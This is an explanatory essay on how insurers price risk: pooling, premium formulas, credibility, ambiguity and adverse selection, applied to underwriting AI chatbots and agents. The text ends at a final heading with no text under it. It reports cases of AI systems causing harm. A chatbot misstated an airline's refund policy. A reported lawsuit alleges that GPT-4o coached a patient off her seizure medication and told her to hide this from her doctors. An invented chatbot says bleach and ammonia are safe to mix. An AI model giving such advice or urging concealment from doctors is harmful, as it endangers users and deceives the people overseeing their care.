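# How insurers price risk, and why underwriting advanced AI systems would need clear requirements

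## What happens when an insurer takes on a risk?

In an insurance contract, the insurer agrees to pay for specified losses that the customer may suffer, in return for a fixed sum called the premium. The customer exchanges an uncertain and possibly ruinous cost for a smaller, certain one. Insurers can offer this because they collect premiums from many customers, most of whom have no loss in a given year, and pay the few who do. Underwriting means deciding whether to insure an applicant, on what terms and at what price.

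*Paying the Price* (Kunreuther, 1998) traces insurance to the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi. A shipowner could borrow money for a voyage with the ship as security and owe nothing if the ship sank. The lender charged more than the ordinary rate of interest for bearing that risk. Businesses now insure their buildings, vehicles and exposure to lawsuits, and companies that build or use artificial intelligence want cover for the losses it may cause. For example, an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions with little or no human supervision, may delete a company's database or give a customer dangerous advice.

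### From application to policy

In this invented example, a chain of ten hardware shops wants insurance against fire and customer lawsuits. Its broker, who represents the buyer, sends an application to an insurer. The underwriter looks at the chain's sales, building construction, sprinklers and past claims, then offers a one-year policy for $60,000. That premium has to cover the average cost of claims for such a customer, plus a loading for expenses, profit and uncertainty.

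Several terms in the policy restrict what the insurer will pay. The chain pays the first $5,000 of each loss (the deductible), and the insurer pays at most $1 million for any one accident (the limit). Exclusions are kinds of loss that the policy doesn't cover at all, such as war damage or injuries that the chain inflicts on purpose.

Policies also set conditions, which are duties the customer must perform to be paid. Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), and ISO's *Commercial General Liability Coverage Form* (2006) has a typical set. The customer must keep the records the insurer needs to calculate the final premium, because the sum paid at the start is only a deposit. The customer also confirms that its statements about itself are accurate and that the insurer relied on them. The chain's answers on the application therefore affect the price,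 and they matter again if the two sides dispute a claim.

### Why many customers are easier to predict than one

Anderson and Brown (2005), in *Risk and Insurance*, a study note for trainee actuaries, explain pooling with a car owner. In a given year the owner has an 80% chance of no accident, a 10% chance of a repair costing 500, an 8% chance of one costing 5,000 and a 2% chance of losing the whole car, worth 15,000. The expected loss is the average of these outcomes weighted by their chances:

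0.10 × 500 + 0.08 × 5,000 + 0.02 × 15,000 = 750

The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically stray from the average, is 2,442. That is 3.26 times the expected loss, so the owner can predict very little about next year's cost from the average.

If an insurer covers 100 such owners whose accidents are independent of one another, the expected total loss rises a hundredfold, to 75,000. The standard deviation rises only tenfold, to about 24,400, because some drivers' bad years are partly offset by other drivers' good ones. In general, if each of *n* independent customers has expected loss μ and standard deviation σ, the total has expected value *n*μ and standard deviation σ√*n*. The ratio of standard deviation to expected value is therefore σ/(μ√*n*), which shrinks as the pool grows. It is 0.326 for 100 owners and would be about 0.03 for 10,000.

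Pooling reduces the insurer's uncertainty relative to the money it handles. It does not make accidents rarer or cheaper, so each owner's expected loss is still 750. The reduction also depends on accidents being independent. If all 100 owners crashed whenever one of them did, the ratio of uncertainty to expected loss would return to 3.26, the same as for a single driver.

Anderson and Brown use the same owner to show how a deductible and a limit reduce the insurer's expected payment. A deductible of 500 eliminates claims for small repairs, which cuts the chance of a claim from 20% to 10% and the expected payment from 750 to 650. Adding a limit of 12,500 lowers the expected payment to 610. Customers who accept these terms can pay less, and the insurer no longer spends money processing trivial claims.

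Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, to protect themselves in years when large claims arrive together. In an example from Kunreuther, the insurer pays the first $50 million of losses from a single disaster and the reinsurer pays the next $50 million. The insurer also pays any losses above $100 million.

### From claim to renewal

Suppose that in March a customer trips over a pallet in one of the hardware shops, breaks a hip and sues for $400,000. Under wording like ISO's, the chain must notify its insurer as soon as practicable, pass on the legal papers and cooperate with the investigation. If it promises the customer money without the insurer's consent, it must pay that money itself. The insurer must defend the chain as well as pay damages, so it hires the lawyers, and it may settle when it sees fit.

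If the case settles for $250,000, the chain pays $5,000 and the insurer pays the rest. If a jury awarded $1.4 million, the chain would have to pay the $400,000 above the limit. If a supplier's defective pallet caused the fall, the chain's right to recover money from the supplier would pass to the insurer.

At the end of the year, the underwriter looks at the chain again. The insurer may renew the policy at the old price or a new one, or ask for changes first. It may also decline to renew, which under the ISO form requires at least 30 days' written notice. Kunreuther gives an early example of renewal terms from 1865, when Edward Manton, president of a company that insured textile mills against fire, wrote after an inspection, "Renew at same if an additional force pump is added." Without the pump, which an inspector could see, the mill would pay a higher rate.

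### The customer's own losses and its liability to others

A fire that destroys the chain's stock is a first-party loss, because it damages the policyholder's own property. The broken hip is a liability claim, because someone else was hurt and wants the chain to pay. To price the fire cover, an underwriter estimates how often such shops burn and what their contents are worth. For liability cover, the underwriter must also estimate how often injured people sue, how often they win, and how much courts award.

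Under the ISO contract form, the insurer pays what the customer "becomes legally obligated to pay as damages", and Insurance Journal (2016) quotes the same words from the 2013 edition. If no court would hold the chain responsible, the insurer owes no damages, however badly someone was hurt, though it may still have to pay for the chain's defence. A change in the law can therefore raise or lower the cost of liability cover even if the number of accidents stays the same.

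For AI, much of that law is still unsettled. An early decision was *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot said that a passenger could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow such requests after travel.

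Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, and that reasonable reliance on it had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal rejected this, holding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

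The general liability policy described above would probably not have paid even that, because its main section covers bodily injury and property damage, and Moffatt had lost only money. Businesses usually insure against financial harm from bad advice or faulty services under a separate errors and omissions policy. The ISO form also excludes damages arising from the loss or corruption of electronic data, such as when an AI agent wipes a client's database. The kind of harm therefore matters to the underwriter as well as the amount, because which policy pays, if any, depends on the kind of harm.

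An insurer can also reduce liability without reducing harm. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that a liability insurer sometimes gains more by spending on lawyers than on prevention. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which maintains a standard for AI agents and works in AI insurance, though the research behind the essay predates that job. The point is easier to believe because it doesn't help AIUC's business.

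### Moral hazard and what makes a risk insurable

Insurance can also weaken a customer's incentive to take care, because someone else pays for the loss. This is called moral hazard. In Kunreuther's illustration, a customer has a 1 in 10 chance of losing $100, so the insurer charges $10. Once insured, the customer grows careless and the chance rises to 3 in 10. The insurer then pays out an average of $30 on each such policy and loses $20. Deductibles help because the customer still bears part of each loss. Inspections and conditions that require particular precautions also help. Adverse selection, in which the worse risks buy more cover, can produce a similar shortfall without anyone changing their behaviour.

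People disagree about whether insurance makes the world more dangerous on balance. Trout accepts that moral hazard is real but argues that insurance can still reduce harm where people were taking too little care to begin with. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours, but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers most of the street saves money on all the houses, so it has reason to reward the work. The argument depends on the insurer being able to tell which houses are fireproof, and Trout concedes that history shows such results are possible but not guaranteed.

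Moral hazard is one reason why insurers will not take on just any risk. MFSA's *Insurable Risk*, a definition from Malta's financial regulator, has much the same conditions as the textbooks:

- **Accidental.** The loss must be outside the customer's control, or the customer could collect at will.
- **Measurable.** The insurer must be able to estimate losses in advance, and to establish what a loss cost once it has happened.
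- **Numerous.** There must be many similar customers exposed to the same danger, or there is no pool.
- **Largely independent.** One event should not strike most of the pool together. Anderson and Brown note that an insurer would avoid covering every shop in one area against fire, because fire spreads.
- **Affordable to cover.** The premium must be one that customers will pay and that still meets the insurer's costs.

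Real risks seldom meet all of these. Anderson and Brown say that an insurer may still cover a risk that falls short, but with special care or by sharing it with other insurers. When a risk is poorly measured, for instance, insurers tend to raise the price before they refuse cover. In a survey reported by Kunreuther, underwriters priced earthquake insurance for a factory. When experts disagreed about both the chance and the size of the loss, the average premium was 1.43 to 1.77 times what underwriters charged for a well-understood risk. Those averages come from only 54 responses, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact figures.

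Kunreuther also sets a condition that the Maltese definition leaves out. The insurer must be able to set a premium for each customer or class of customers, so it must know how one customer's risk compares with another's.

### Three kinds of AI customer

Three kinds of firm may want insurance for the same AI system. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, give examples of each. (The lead author is the same Trout of AIUC; the co-authors include people from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI.)

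A foundation model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains a large general-purpose model that many products are built on. A product developer builds something more specific on top of it, as Cursor does for programmers and Harvey does for lawyers. A deployer, such as the bank JP Morgan Chase, the health care provider Kaiser Permanente or the law firm Orrick, uses the finished system in its own business. One firm can have more than one of these roles. For example, OpenAI trains models and also offers ChatGPT directly to the public.

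Suppose the hardware chain puts a chatbot on its website. A small software company built the chatbot using a foundation model from a large AI developer. A customer asks whether it is safe to mix bleach with an ammonia cleaner, and the chatbot says yes. The mixture gives off toxic gas, and the customer ends up in hospital.

The customer would most obviously sue the chain, the deployer. On the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the chain is responsible for what its website tells people. Because this case, unlike *Moffatt*, involves a bodily injury, the chain's general liability insurer would probably have to defend the case unless an exclusion applied. The chain may also have first-party losses if it has to shut the chatbot down and pay staff to answer questions instead.

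The customer or the chain could bring a claim against the software company. So could the chain's insurer, which takes over the chain's right of recovery once it has paid. Any of them might argue that a competent product developer would have tested the chatbot on questions about chemicals or blocked such questions. The outcome may depend largely on the contract between the chain and the software company, which could, for example, cap what one can recover from the other.

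The customer might also sue the foundation model developer, as people have begun to do. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI in California over their daughter's death. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). In other families' cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes the developer's legal responsibility as an open question. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July 2026 to have a defamation suit over its AI's false statements dismissed. That ruling does not make Google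 liable, but a company that must keep defending a case must keep paying lawyers, and so must any insurer with a duty to defend it.

One wrong answer about bleach could lead to claims under three policies, and the three policyholders present different risks. The model developer can change how the model behaves everywhere it is used but knows little about any particular shop. The software company can add filters and tests. The chain decides whether its chatbot should discuss chemicals and whether an employee checks its answers.

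Firms of the same kind also differ in risk. Trout and colleagues compare two voice agents that give customers financial advice. The two may look alike on an application form, but if only one has robust output filters and proper human oversight, their remaining risks are very different. An underwriter who cannot see that difference has to charge both firms the same premium.

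## How does an insurer calculate a premium?

An insurer sells a policy before it knows what the policy will cost, and sometimes doesn't find out for years, so it bases the premium on an estimate of future claims. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, sets out the standard calculation.

### Expected loss

The insurer first chooses a unit for measuring exposure, the amount of activity it insures. For home insurance, the unit is one house covered for one year. For US workers' compensation, which pays employees injured at work, it is usually $100 of payroll. The insurer then estimates the frequency, or number of claims per unit, and the severity, or average size of a claim. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss per unit, which actuaries call the pure premium.

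In an example from Werner and Modlin, 2 million units of exposure produce 100,000 claims that cost $300 million in total. The frequency is 5%, the severity is $3,000 and the expected loss is $150 per unit. Dividing $300 million by 2 million gives the same answer, but actuaries analyze frequency and severity separately because they change for different reasons. Sprinklers, for example, may not prevent any fires but can greatly reduce the cost of each one.

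The choice of unit affects what an insurer can learn from its claims. Suppose a company's chatbot answers twice as many questions as last year and makes half as many mistakes per question. The company's yearly claims may not change, so an insurer that counts claims per company would see no improvement. If it counted claims per question instead, it would see the frequency fall by half.

### From expected loss to premium

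Some expenses are about the same for every policy, such as the cost of issuing it. Others are a percentage of the premium, such as the broker's commission and premium taxes. Insurers usually set their profit target as a percentage too. If L is the expected loss (including the cost of handling claims), F the fixed expense, V the share of the premium that goes on variable expenses and Q the share for profit, then the premium P must satisfy

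P = L + F + (V + Q) × P

Solving for P gives

P = (L + F) / (1 − V − Q)

Suppose an insurer sells liability policies to small software companies. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Each company has a 2% chance of a claim in a given year, and the average claim costs $500,000 including lawyers, so the expected loss is $10,000. Fixed expenses are $1,000 per policy, and variable expenses and profit together take 25% of the premium. The premium is

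($10,000 + $1,000) / (1 − 0.25) = $14,667

Adding 25% to the $11,000 of costs would give a premium of $13,750, which is too little. A quarter of that would go to variable expenses and profit, leaving about $10,313 to cover the $11,000.

The insurer's expected loss ratio, which is claims costs divided by premiums, is $10,000 / $14,667, or 68%. If the true frequency were 3%, claims would average $15,000 per policy and the loss ratio would be 102%. The insurer would pay out more in claims than it had collected in premiums, even before paying its other expenses.

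### Bringing old losses up to date

Insurers estimate frequency and severity mainly from past claims. They use these estimates to predict future costs, and do not set premiums to recover past losses. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (2021) defines a rate, the price per unit of exposure, as "an estimate of the expected value of future costs".

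Actuaries make two adjustments to past claims before using them for this purpose. The first is for development. Claims from recent years are incomplete, because customers haven't yet reported some accidents and some open cases will cost more than the insurer first thought. Actuaries look at how much older claims grew before they closed, and assume that recent ones will grow similarly. The second is for trend, the change in the number or cost of claims from one period to the next, for example because medical care or lawyers become more expensive.

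Werner and Modlin use a timeline to show that the two adjustments don't overlap. In their example, an insurer uses 2010 claims to price one-year policies it will sell during 2012. The average 2010 claim happened in mid-2010 and took 18 months to settle. The average claim on the new policies will happen around the start of 2013 and settle in mid-2014. The actuary applies 30 months of trend to get from one accident date to the other and 18 months of development to get from the accident to the final bill.

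The $500,000 average claim in the software example could have come from such a calculation. Suppose claims from the earlier period average $330,000 so far, and similar claims have usually grown by 25% before closing. That brings the average to $412,500. If costs then rise by 8% a year for 30 months, the average becomes about $500,000. An insurer that used the original $330,000 would have charged $10,133, about $4,500 too little.

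Rising costs most affect insurers that cover the upper part of large claims. If a $1.1 million claim grows by 10%, to $1.21 million, an insurer with a $1 million limit still pays $1 million. A second insurer that covers the amount above that limit pays $210,000 instead of $100,000.

These methods work best when the insured activity stays much the same. Werner and Modlin list changes that may require an actuary to restate old figures, such as new laws or a different mix of customers. The actuary can make these adjustments if they know what changed and roughly how much difference it made. But if the software companies replace their support staff with AI agents, their old claims will reflect human mistakes, and the insurer couldn't predict how often the agents will fail by extending the trend in those claims. If the companies also switch to a new model every few months, last year's claims may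 involve a model that is no longer in use, and many of those claims will still be open.

### How much weight to give a group's own claims

Even up-to-date figures can mislead when there are few claims behind them. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, a textbook chapter on this problem, imagine that employers of carpenters pay $10 per $100 of payroll for workers' compensation. Recent claims suggest that $5 would be enough. The carpenters may really be safer than insurers thought, or they may just have been lucky. Actuaries compromise with a weighted average:

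Estimate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × other information

Z is the credibility of the group's own experience, and lies between 0 and 1. If Z were 0.4, the carpenters' new rate would be $8. The other information here is the current rate, but in other cases it might be the industry average or the record of a similar group.

The most common way to choose Z, the classical method, starts with the number of claims that would justify full weight (Z = 1). A widely used standard requires a 90% chance that the observed number of claims is within 5% of its true average. If claims arrive independently at a steady rate and the expected number is *n*, the standard deviation is √*n*. About 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, so the standard requires 0.05*n* to equal 1.645√*n*. This gives

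*n* = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

At a frequency of 2%, an insurer would need about 54,100 policy-years to collect that many claims. It could do this by insuring 10,820 software companies for five years.

A group with fewer claims gets partial weight, equal to the square root of its share of the full standard. For 50 claims, the weight is Z = √(50 / 1,082), or about 0.21. Mahler and Dean show that using the square root limits the random variation a small group adds to the estimate to no more than a group with full credibility would add.

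Suppose the 2% frequency for software companies is an industry average, and one insurer's own customers have had 50 claims in 2,000 policy-years, a frequency of 2.5%. The estimate for those customers is

0.21 × 2.5% + 0.79 × 2% = 2.105%

This raises the premium from $14,667 to about $15,367. If the insurer had relied entirely on its own 50 claims, it would have charged $18,000.

The figure of 1,082 claims is partly a convention. Mahler and Dean say that choosing a 90% chance of being within 5% involves somewhat arbitrary judgement, and that for familiar problems someone may have made the choice decades ago. A stricter standard, with a 99% chance of being within 1%, would require 66,349 claims.

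The 1,082 standard also covers only the number of claims. To estimate the expected loss, an insurer must also know their average size, which a few enormous claims can distort. In one of Mahler and Dean's examples, the standard deviation of claim sizes is twice the average claim, and the requirement rises fivefold to 5,410 claims. By that standard, 50 claims would get a weight of just under 0.10. Actuaries often cap the largest claims in their data to make the remaining costs easier to predict.

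An insurer could reach these numbers sooner by grouping more kinds of customer together, but the average might then describe none of them well. The Casualty Actuarial Society tells actuaries to balance the similarity of the customers in a group against the volume of data. Narrower groups describe their members more accurately until they become too small to show a reliable pattern. If a product is too new to have produced any claims, Z is zero and the price depends entirely on other information.

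### Charging for uncertainty and capital

Customers with the same expected loss may still pay different premiums. The software company above has a 2% chance of a $500,000 claim, while another invented company has a 0.1% chance of a $10 million claim. Both have an expected loss of $10,000.

If the insurer sells 1,000 policies of the first kind, it expects 20 claims costing $10 million in total. If it sells 1,000 of the second kind, it expects one claim costing $10 million. But there is about an 8% chance that the second group will produce three or more claims, which would cost at least $30 million, while the insurer would have collected less than $15 million in premiums. For the first group to cost that much, it would have to produce 60 claims instead of 20. That is extremely unlikely if the claims are independent, but much less so if one cause can produce many claims at once.

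To survive such a year, the insurer must hold capital, which is money beyond what it expects to need for claims and expenses. Its investors expect a return on that money, and customers pay for it through the premium. Suppose the 25% share in the formula already covers the capital behind the first kind of policy. The second kind needs an extra $20,000 of capital per policy, on which investors want 10% a year. That adds $2,000 to the insurer's costs, and the premium becomes

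($10,000 + $1,000 + $2,000) / 0.75 = $17,333

Older formulas for pricing commercial insurance left out capital and added a margin that was a fixed multiple of expected losses, according to IRMI's *The Evolution of Commercial Insurance Pricing*. Under such a formula, both software companies would pay the same premium. The choice of formula matters most for small insurance programmes with volatile claims. IRMI's *Fair Premiums, Risk Margins, and Solvency Considerations in Commercial Insurance Pricing* argues that these programmes must charge enough to cover losses well above the average, because a bad year could leave them unable to pay claims.

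### What underwriters charge when the odds are unclear

In the examples above, the insurer knew the chance of a claim, but insurers often have only rough or conflicting estimates, as in the earthquake survey described earlier. Economists call this ambiguity. *Insurer ambiguity and market failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports surveys of how insurance professionals price it.

In a survey sent to underwriters at 190 US insurance companies, 171 people at 43 companies replied. Some of them priced liability cover for the owner of an underground tank of toxic chemicals. In every version of the scenario, the best estimate was a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, so the expected loss was $10,000. In some versions experts disagreed widely about the chance of a leak, and in some the loss could be anything from nothing to $2 million.

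| What the underwriter knew | Average premium, before expenses |
|---|---|
| Chance and size of loss both well established | $17,500 |
| Size of loss uncertain | $24,400 |
| Chance of loss disputed | $27,000 |
| Chance disputed and size uncertain | $32,300 |

Underwriters pricing insurance for a tank charged well over the expected loss even when they knew the probability and size of the loss. When both were uncertain, they charged 85% more than that. Only 32 people priced the tank, but underwriters who priced an unspecified risk followed the same pattern.

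The 463 actuaries who answered a postal survey behaved similarly. Some priced a warranty on 100,000 computers, each with a 1% chance of needing a $100 repair. The typical price was about $1.05 per computer when the chance was well established and failures were independent, and about $2 when the chance was ambiguous. Each version had only 14 to 22 respondents. One actuary recorded the calculation for a 35% chance of a $100,000 loss. The premium was exactly the expected loss, $35,000, when the probability was known. When it was ambiguous, the actuary multiplied this by 1.25, wrote "Conf factor" beside it and charged $43,750.

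Insurers respond to some kinds of ignorance by refusing cover instead of raising the price. Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed reinsurance underwriters, but only 9% responded, so the researchers also interviewed some. These underwriters would usually accept an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, at a higher premium. They tended to decline at any price when they suspected that they were missing an important fact or could not tell how good their information was. The customer might know the missing fact and be buying cover because of it.

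In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), Cabantous, Hilton, Kunreuther and colleagues asked 80 US insurance professionals, most of them actuaries, to price cover for homes that might suffer $100,000 of damage from fire, flood or a hurricane. Participants used estimates from two modelling firms. When both firms put the yearly chance of damage at 1%, the average premium was $1,281. It was 25% higher ($1,596) when both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and 30% higher than the 1% case ($1,668) when one firm estimated 0.5% and the other 2%.

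Part of that increase may be arithmetic. The ordinary average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so a participant who used that average would expect a loss of $1,250 instead of $1,000. Cabantous and colleagues tried to correct for this but subtracted $1,125, which is too little. Subtracting $1,250 gives an average markup over expected loss of about $857 for the shared range and $823 for the conflicting estimates, compared with $632 when the firms agreed on 1%. Ambiguity still seems to raise the price, but by less than in the headline figures.

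All these prices were answers to hypothetical questions, so nobody risked losing a customer to a cheaper rival. *Premium Foundations*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, distinguishes between the "technical price", which an actuary builds up from costs, and the price the market will bear. Competition may prevent an insurer from charging the full amount its underwriters would like to add for ambiguity.

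Charging more for ambiguity can be sensible. *Ambiguity and Insurance*, a theoretical paper, models an insurer that wants to maximise profit while keeping its chance of ruin low. If estimates of that chance vary widely, a cautious insurer holds more capital and must charge for it. But some of the extra charge may be unnecessary. Kunreuther and colleagues warn that an underwriter may add a margin for ambiguity without realising that the actuary has already added one, and suggest that actuaries tell underwriters what they have added. Formal methods don't help much with this for catastrophes. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, argues that the prevailing ways of pricing catastrophe insurance leave out the ambiguity in the models.

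Better information can also lower the price. Kunreuther and colleagues propose that insurers require an inspection of each underground tank. Testing a tank cost about $1,000 at the time, while the gap between the most and least uncertain cases in the survey was $14,800 a year. No test would remove all of that uncertainty, but removing a small part would be enough to pay for the test.

### Pricing a risk with no claims history

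An insurer pricing a new product has no claims of its own to analyse, so it looks for other data and relies on judgement more than it would for an established product. But the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001) describes even standard published rates as a combination of statistical methods and professional judgement.

Suppose an underwriter has to price liability cover for a company's new customer service chatbot. The underwriter might start with claims over bad advice from human staff as an analogy, and ask engineers how the chatbot's mistakes are likely to differ. The underwriter would then list some scenarios and guess the chance and cost of each. The figures below are invented.

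| Scenario | Chance per year | Cost | Expected loss, no limit | Expected loss, $1 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice costs a customer money | 3% | $50,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Chatbot leaks customer records | 0.5% | $600,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Dangerous advice injures several people | 0.05% | $8 million | $4,000 | $500 |
| Total | | | $8,500 | $5,000 |

The last scenario is the hardest to estimate, and without a limit it accounts for almost half of the expected loss. If it is actually four times as likely as the underwriter estimated, the total expected loss without a limit rises from $8,500 to $20,500. With a $1 million limit, the total rises only from $5,000 to $6,500. A low limit therefore protects the insurer from an error in its least certain estimate as well as from a large claim, but the customer would bear the other $7 million if that scenario occurred.

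If the underwriter applies the actuary's factor of 1.25 to the $5,000 and uses the same expenses as before, the premium is ($6,250 + $1,000) / 0.75, or $9,667. The insurer can change the price at renewal, but it will not have learned much from claims by then. If it covers 100 such companies and receives four claims in the first year, the credibility of those claims is √(4 / 1,082), or about 0.06. The second year's price will still depend mostly on the original guesses, unless the insurer learns more about the chatbots in some other way.

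### The US standard for rates

The usual legal standard in the United States is that an insurance rate must not be "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory", a phrase Insurance Journal (2021) quotes from the Casualty Actuarial Society's statement. A rate is excessive if it is too high for the cover it buys, and inadequate if it is too low to pay the expected claims and expenses. Inadequate rates can leave customers with a bankrupt insurer.

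The Casualty Actuarial Society first published the statement in 1988, and its board withdrew it in 2020. Regulators and consumer groups objected because they were concerned that the withdrawal could force states to rewrite insurance laws or regulations (Carrier Management, 2021). The society reinstated the statement in May 2021 for use in US-regulated pricing.

Insurers may still charge customers different prices, as long as the differences reflect expected costs. Werner and Modlin compare a steelworker on high-rise buildings with an office clerk. Charging the same rate for workers' compensation would be inequitable because the steelworker is more likely to be hurt at work, so the steelworker's employer should pay more. Insurers have decades of injury claims to support that difference. An insurer that wants to charge less for a chatbot because an employee checks its answers also needs reason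 to believe that checking reduces claims, but it may have very few claims to examine for a new product.

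## What happens when an insurer cannot tell good risks from bad ones?

When careful and careless firms pay the same premium, the careful ones pay for some of the careless ones' claims. Some careful firms will decide the cover isn't worth the price, leaving the insurer with customers who cost more on average, a process called adverse selection.

### How good customers leave

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains the problem using used cars. Owners know from experience whether their cars are reliable, but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and don't sell. This lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, so buyers will pay even less.

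In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at 1.5 times that, so every car should be sold. But at any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars have a quality below *p* will sell. Those cars have an average quality of *p*/2, which is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer. Since that is less than the price, nobody buys.

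Insurance buyers know more about their own risk than the insurer does, so a rising price drives away the good risks. Akerlof used this to explain why Americans over 65 struggled to buy medical insurance before the government provided it. As the price rose, only people who were fairly sure of needing treatment would pay it. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. This gap is weak evidence for the theory, because most medical insurance came through employers and many people over 65 had retired.

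### Ten firms and one price

In this invented example, ten firms have expected losses of $10,000, $20,000 and so on up to $100,000 a year. Each firm knows its own figure and will pay up to 25% more than that to avoid an unpredictable bill. The insurer has no expenses and can't tell the firms apart, so it charges all its customers one price, equal to their average expected loss.

| Round | Price | Firms that buy, by expected loss | Their average expected loss |
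|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $55,000 | Six: $50,000 to $100,000 | $75,000 |
| 2 | $75,000 | Five: $60,000 to $100,000 | $80,000 |
| 3 | $80,000 | Four: $70,000 to $100,000 | $85,000 |
| 4 | $85,000 | Four: $70,000 to $100,000 | $85,000 |

In the first round, the price is $55,000 and the $40,000 firm would pay at most $50,000, so it leaves along with the three safer firms. The six that stay pay $330,000 in premiums and cost $450,000 in claims. The insurer raises its price to $75,000 to cover those claims, which drives out the $50,000 firm, and a further rise to $80,000 drives out the $60,000 firm. The price settles at $85,000 because the $70,000 firm will pay up to $87,500 and therefore stays.

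The insurer could profit from covering any of the six uninsured firms if it could recognise that firm. For example, the $60,000 firm would willingly pay $70,000. Now suppose the insurer can divide the firms into two equal classes but still can't tell the firms within each class apart.

| Class, by expected loss | Round | Price | Firms that buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $50,000 | 1 | $30,000 | Three: $30,000 to $50,000 |
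| | 2 | $40,000 | Two: $40,000 and $50,000 |
| | 3 | $45,000 | Two: $40,000 and $50,000 |
| $60,000 to $100,000 | 1 | $80,000 | Four: $70,000 to $100,000 |
| | 2 | $85,000 | Four: $70,000 to $100,000 |

The insurer now covers six firms. With five classes of two firms each, it covers nine. In the safest class, the price starts at $15,000, the $10,000 firm leaves, and the price rises to $20,000 for the remaining firm. In the other four classes, which open at $35,000, $55,000, $75,000 and $95,000, both firms buy in the first round.

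Better sorting therefore lets insurers cover more firms, but it doesn't lower the price for all of them. With five classes, the $70,000 firm pays $75,000 instead of $85,000, while the $100,000 firm pays $95,000.

The result also depends on how much firms are willing to pay for insurance. At a single price, seven of the ten would stay insured if each would pay up to double its expected loss, but only the riskiest firm would stay if each would pay at most 5% more than its expected loss.

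### Letting customers sort themselves

An insurer can learn something about its customers from the policies they choose. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, studied a market with two kinds of customer, who differ only in their chance of a loss. Each customer knows their own risk and may buy only one policy.

Suppose each firm has $100,000 and might lose $80,000 of it. (These figures are invented too.) The chance is 10% for a careful firm and 30% for a careless one, so their expected losses are $8,000 and $24,000. An insurer offers two policies:

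- Full cover for $24,000.
- Cover with a $64,000 deductible for $1,600.

A careful firm chooses the deductible, which costs it $8,000 a year on average, including the losses it bears itself. A careless firm would also save money on average, since the same policy would cost it $20,800. But it would have a 30% chance of ending the year with only $34,400. If it dislikes risk enough, it will pay the extra $3,200 for certainty. (The example assumes that firms value money by its square root, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before.)

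A small deductible would not separate the two kinds of firm. If the insurer offered a policy with a $5,000 deductible for $7,500, the careless firms would buy it too, and each would cost the insurer an average of $22,500 in claims. Careful firms therefore have to accept a large deductible to get a low price.

The careless firms do not gain from what the careful ones lose, because their premiums cover the full cost of their own claims. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that if high-risk customers disclosed their risk, everyone else could be better off and the high-risk customers would be no worse off.

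### Why the market may not settle

If only 5% of the firms are careless, the average expected loss is $8,800, and a rival insurer can offer every firm full cover at about that price. Careful firms will pay $800 more than their expected loss to avoid the $64,000 deductible, and careless firms will save $15,200, so both will abandon the original policies.

The new policy doesn't last either. Another insurer can offer a $5,000 deductible for $8,200. A firm that switches saves $600 in premium but must pay the first $5,000 of any loss, which costs a careful firm $500 on average and a careless one $1,500. Only the careful firms switch, and the new insurer makes about $700 on each. The insurer that offered full cover keeps the careless firms, which each pay $8,800 and cost it $24,000. If it withdraws its policy, those firms move to the new insurer, which then starts to lose money.

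Rothschild and Stiglitz show that this can happen when there are few high-risk customers or when the two groups are nearly alike. No set of policies is then stable, because some insurer can always profit by offering a different one. If 30% of the firms in the example were careless, full cover for everyone would cost $12,800. Careful firms would then prefer the large deductible, so the rival offer would fail.

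Later economists have questioned how much of this instability comes from the model's assumptions. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko let customers and insurers choose what to disclose, and found that a stable outcome always exists. In that outcome, everyone buys the same basic policy, and high-risk customers secretly buy more cover elsewhere at a price that reflects their risk. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) developed another model of competition, noting that the original often has no equilibrium. The claim that good risks receive too little cover is therefore better supported than the claim that prices will never settle.

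### Harvard's health plans

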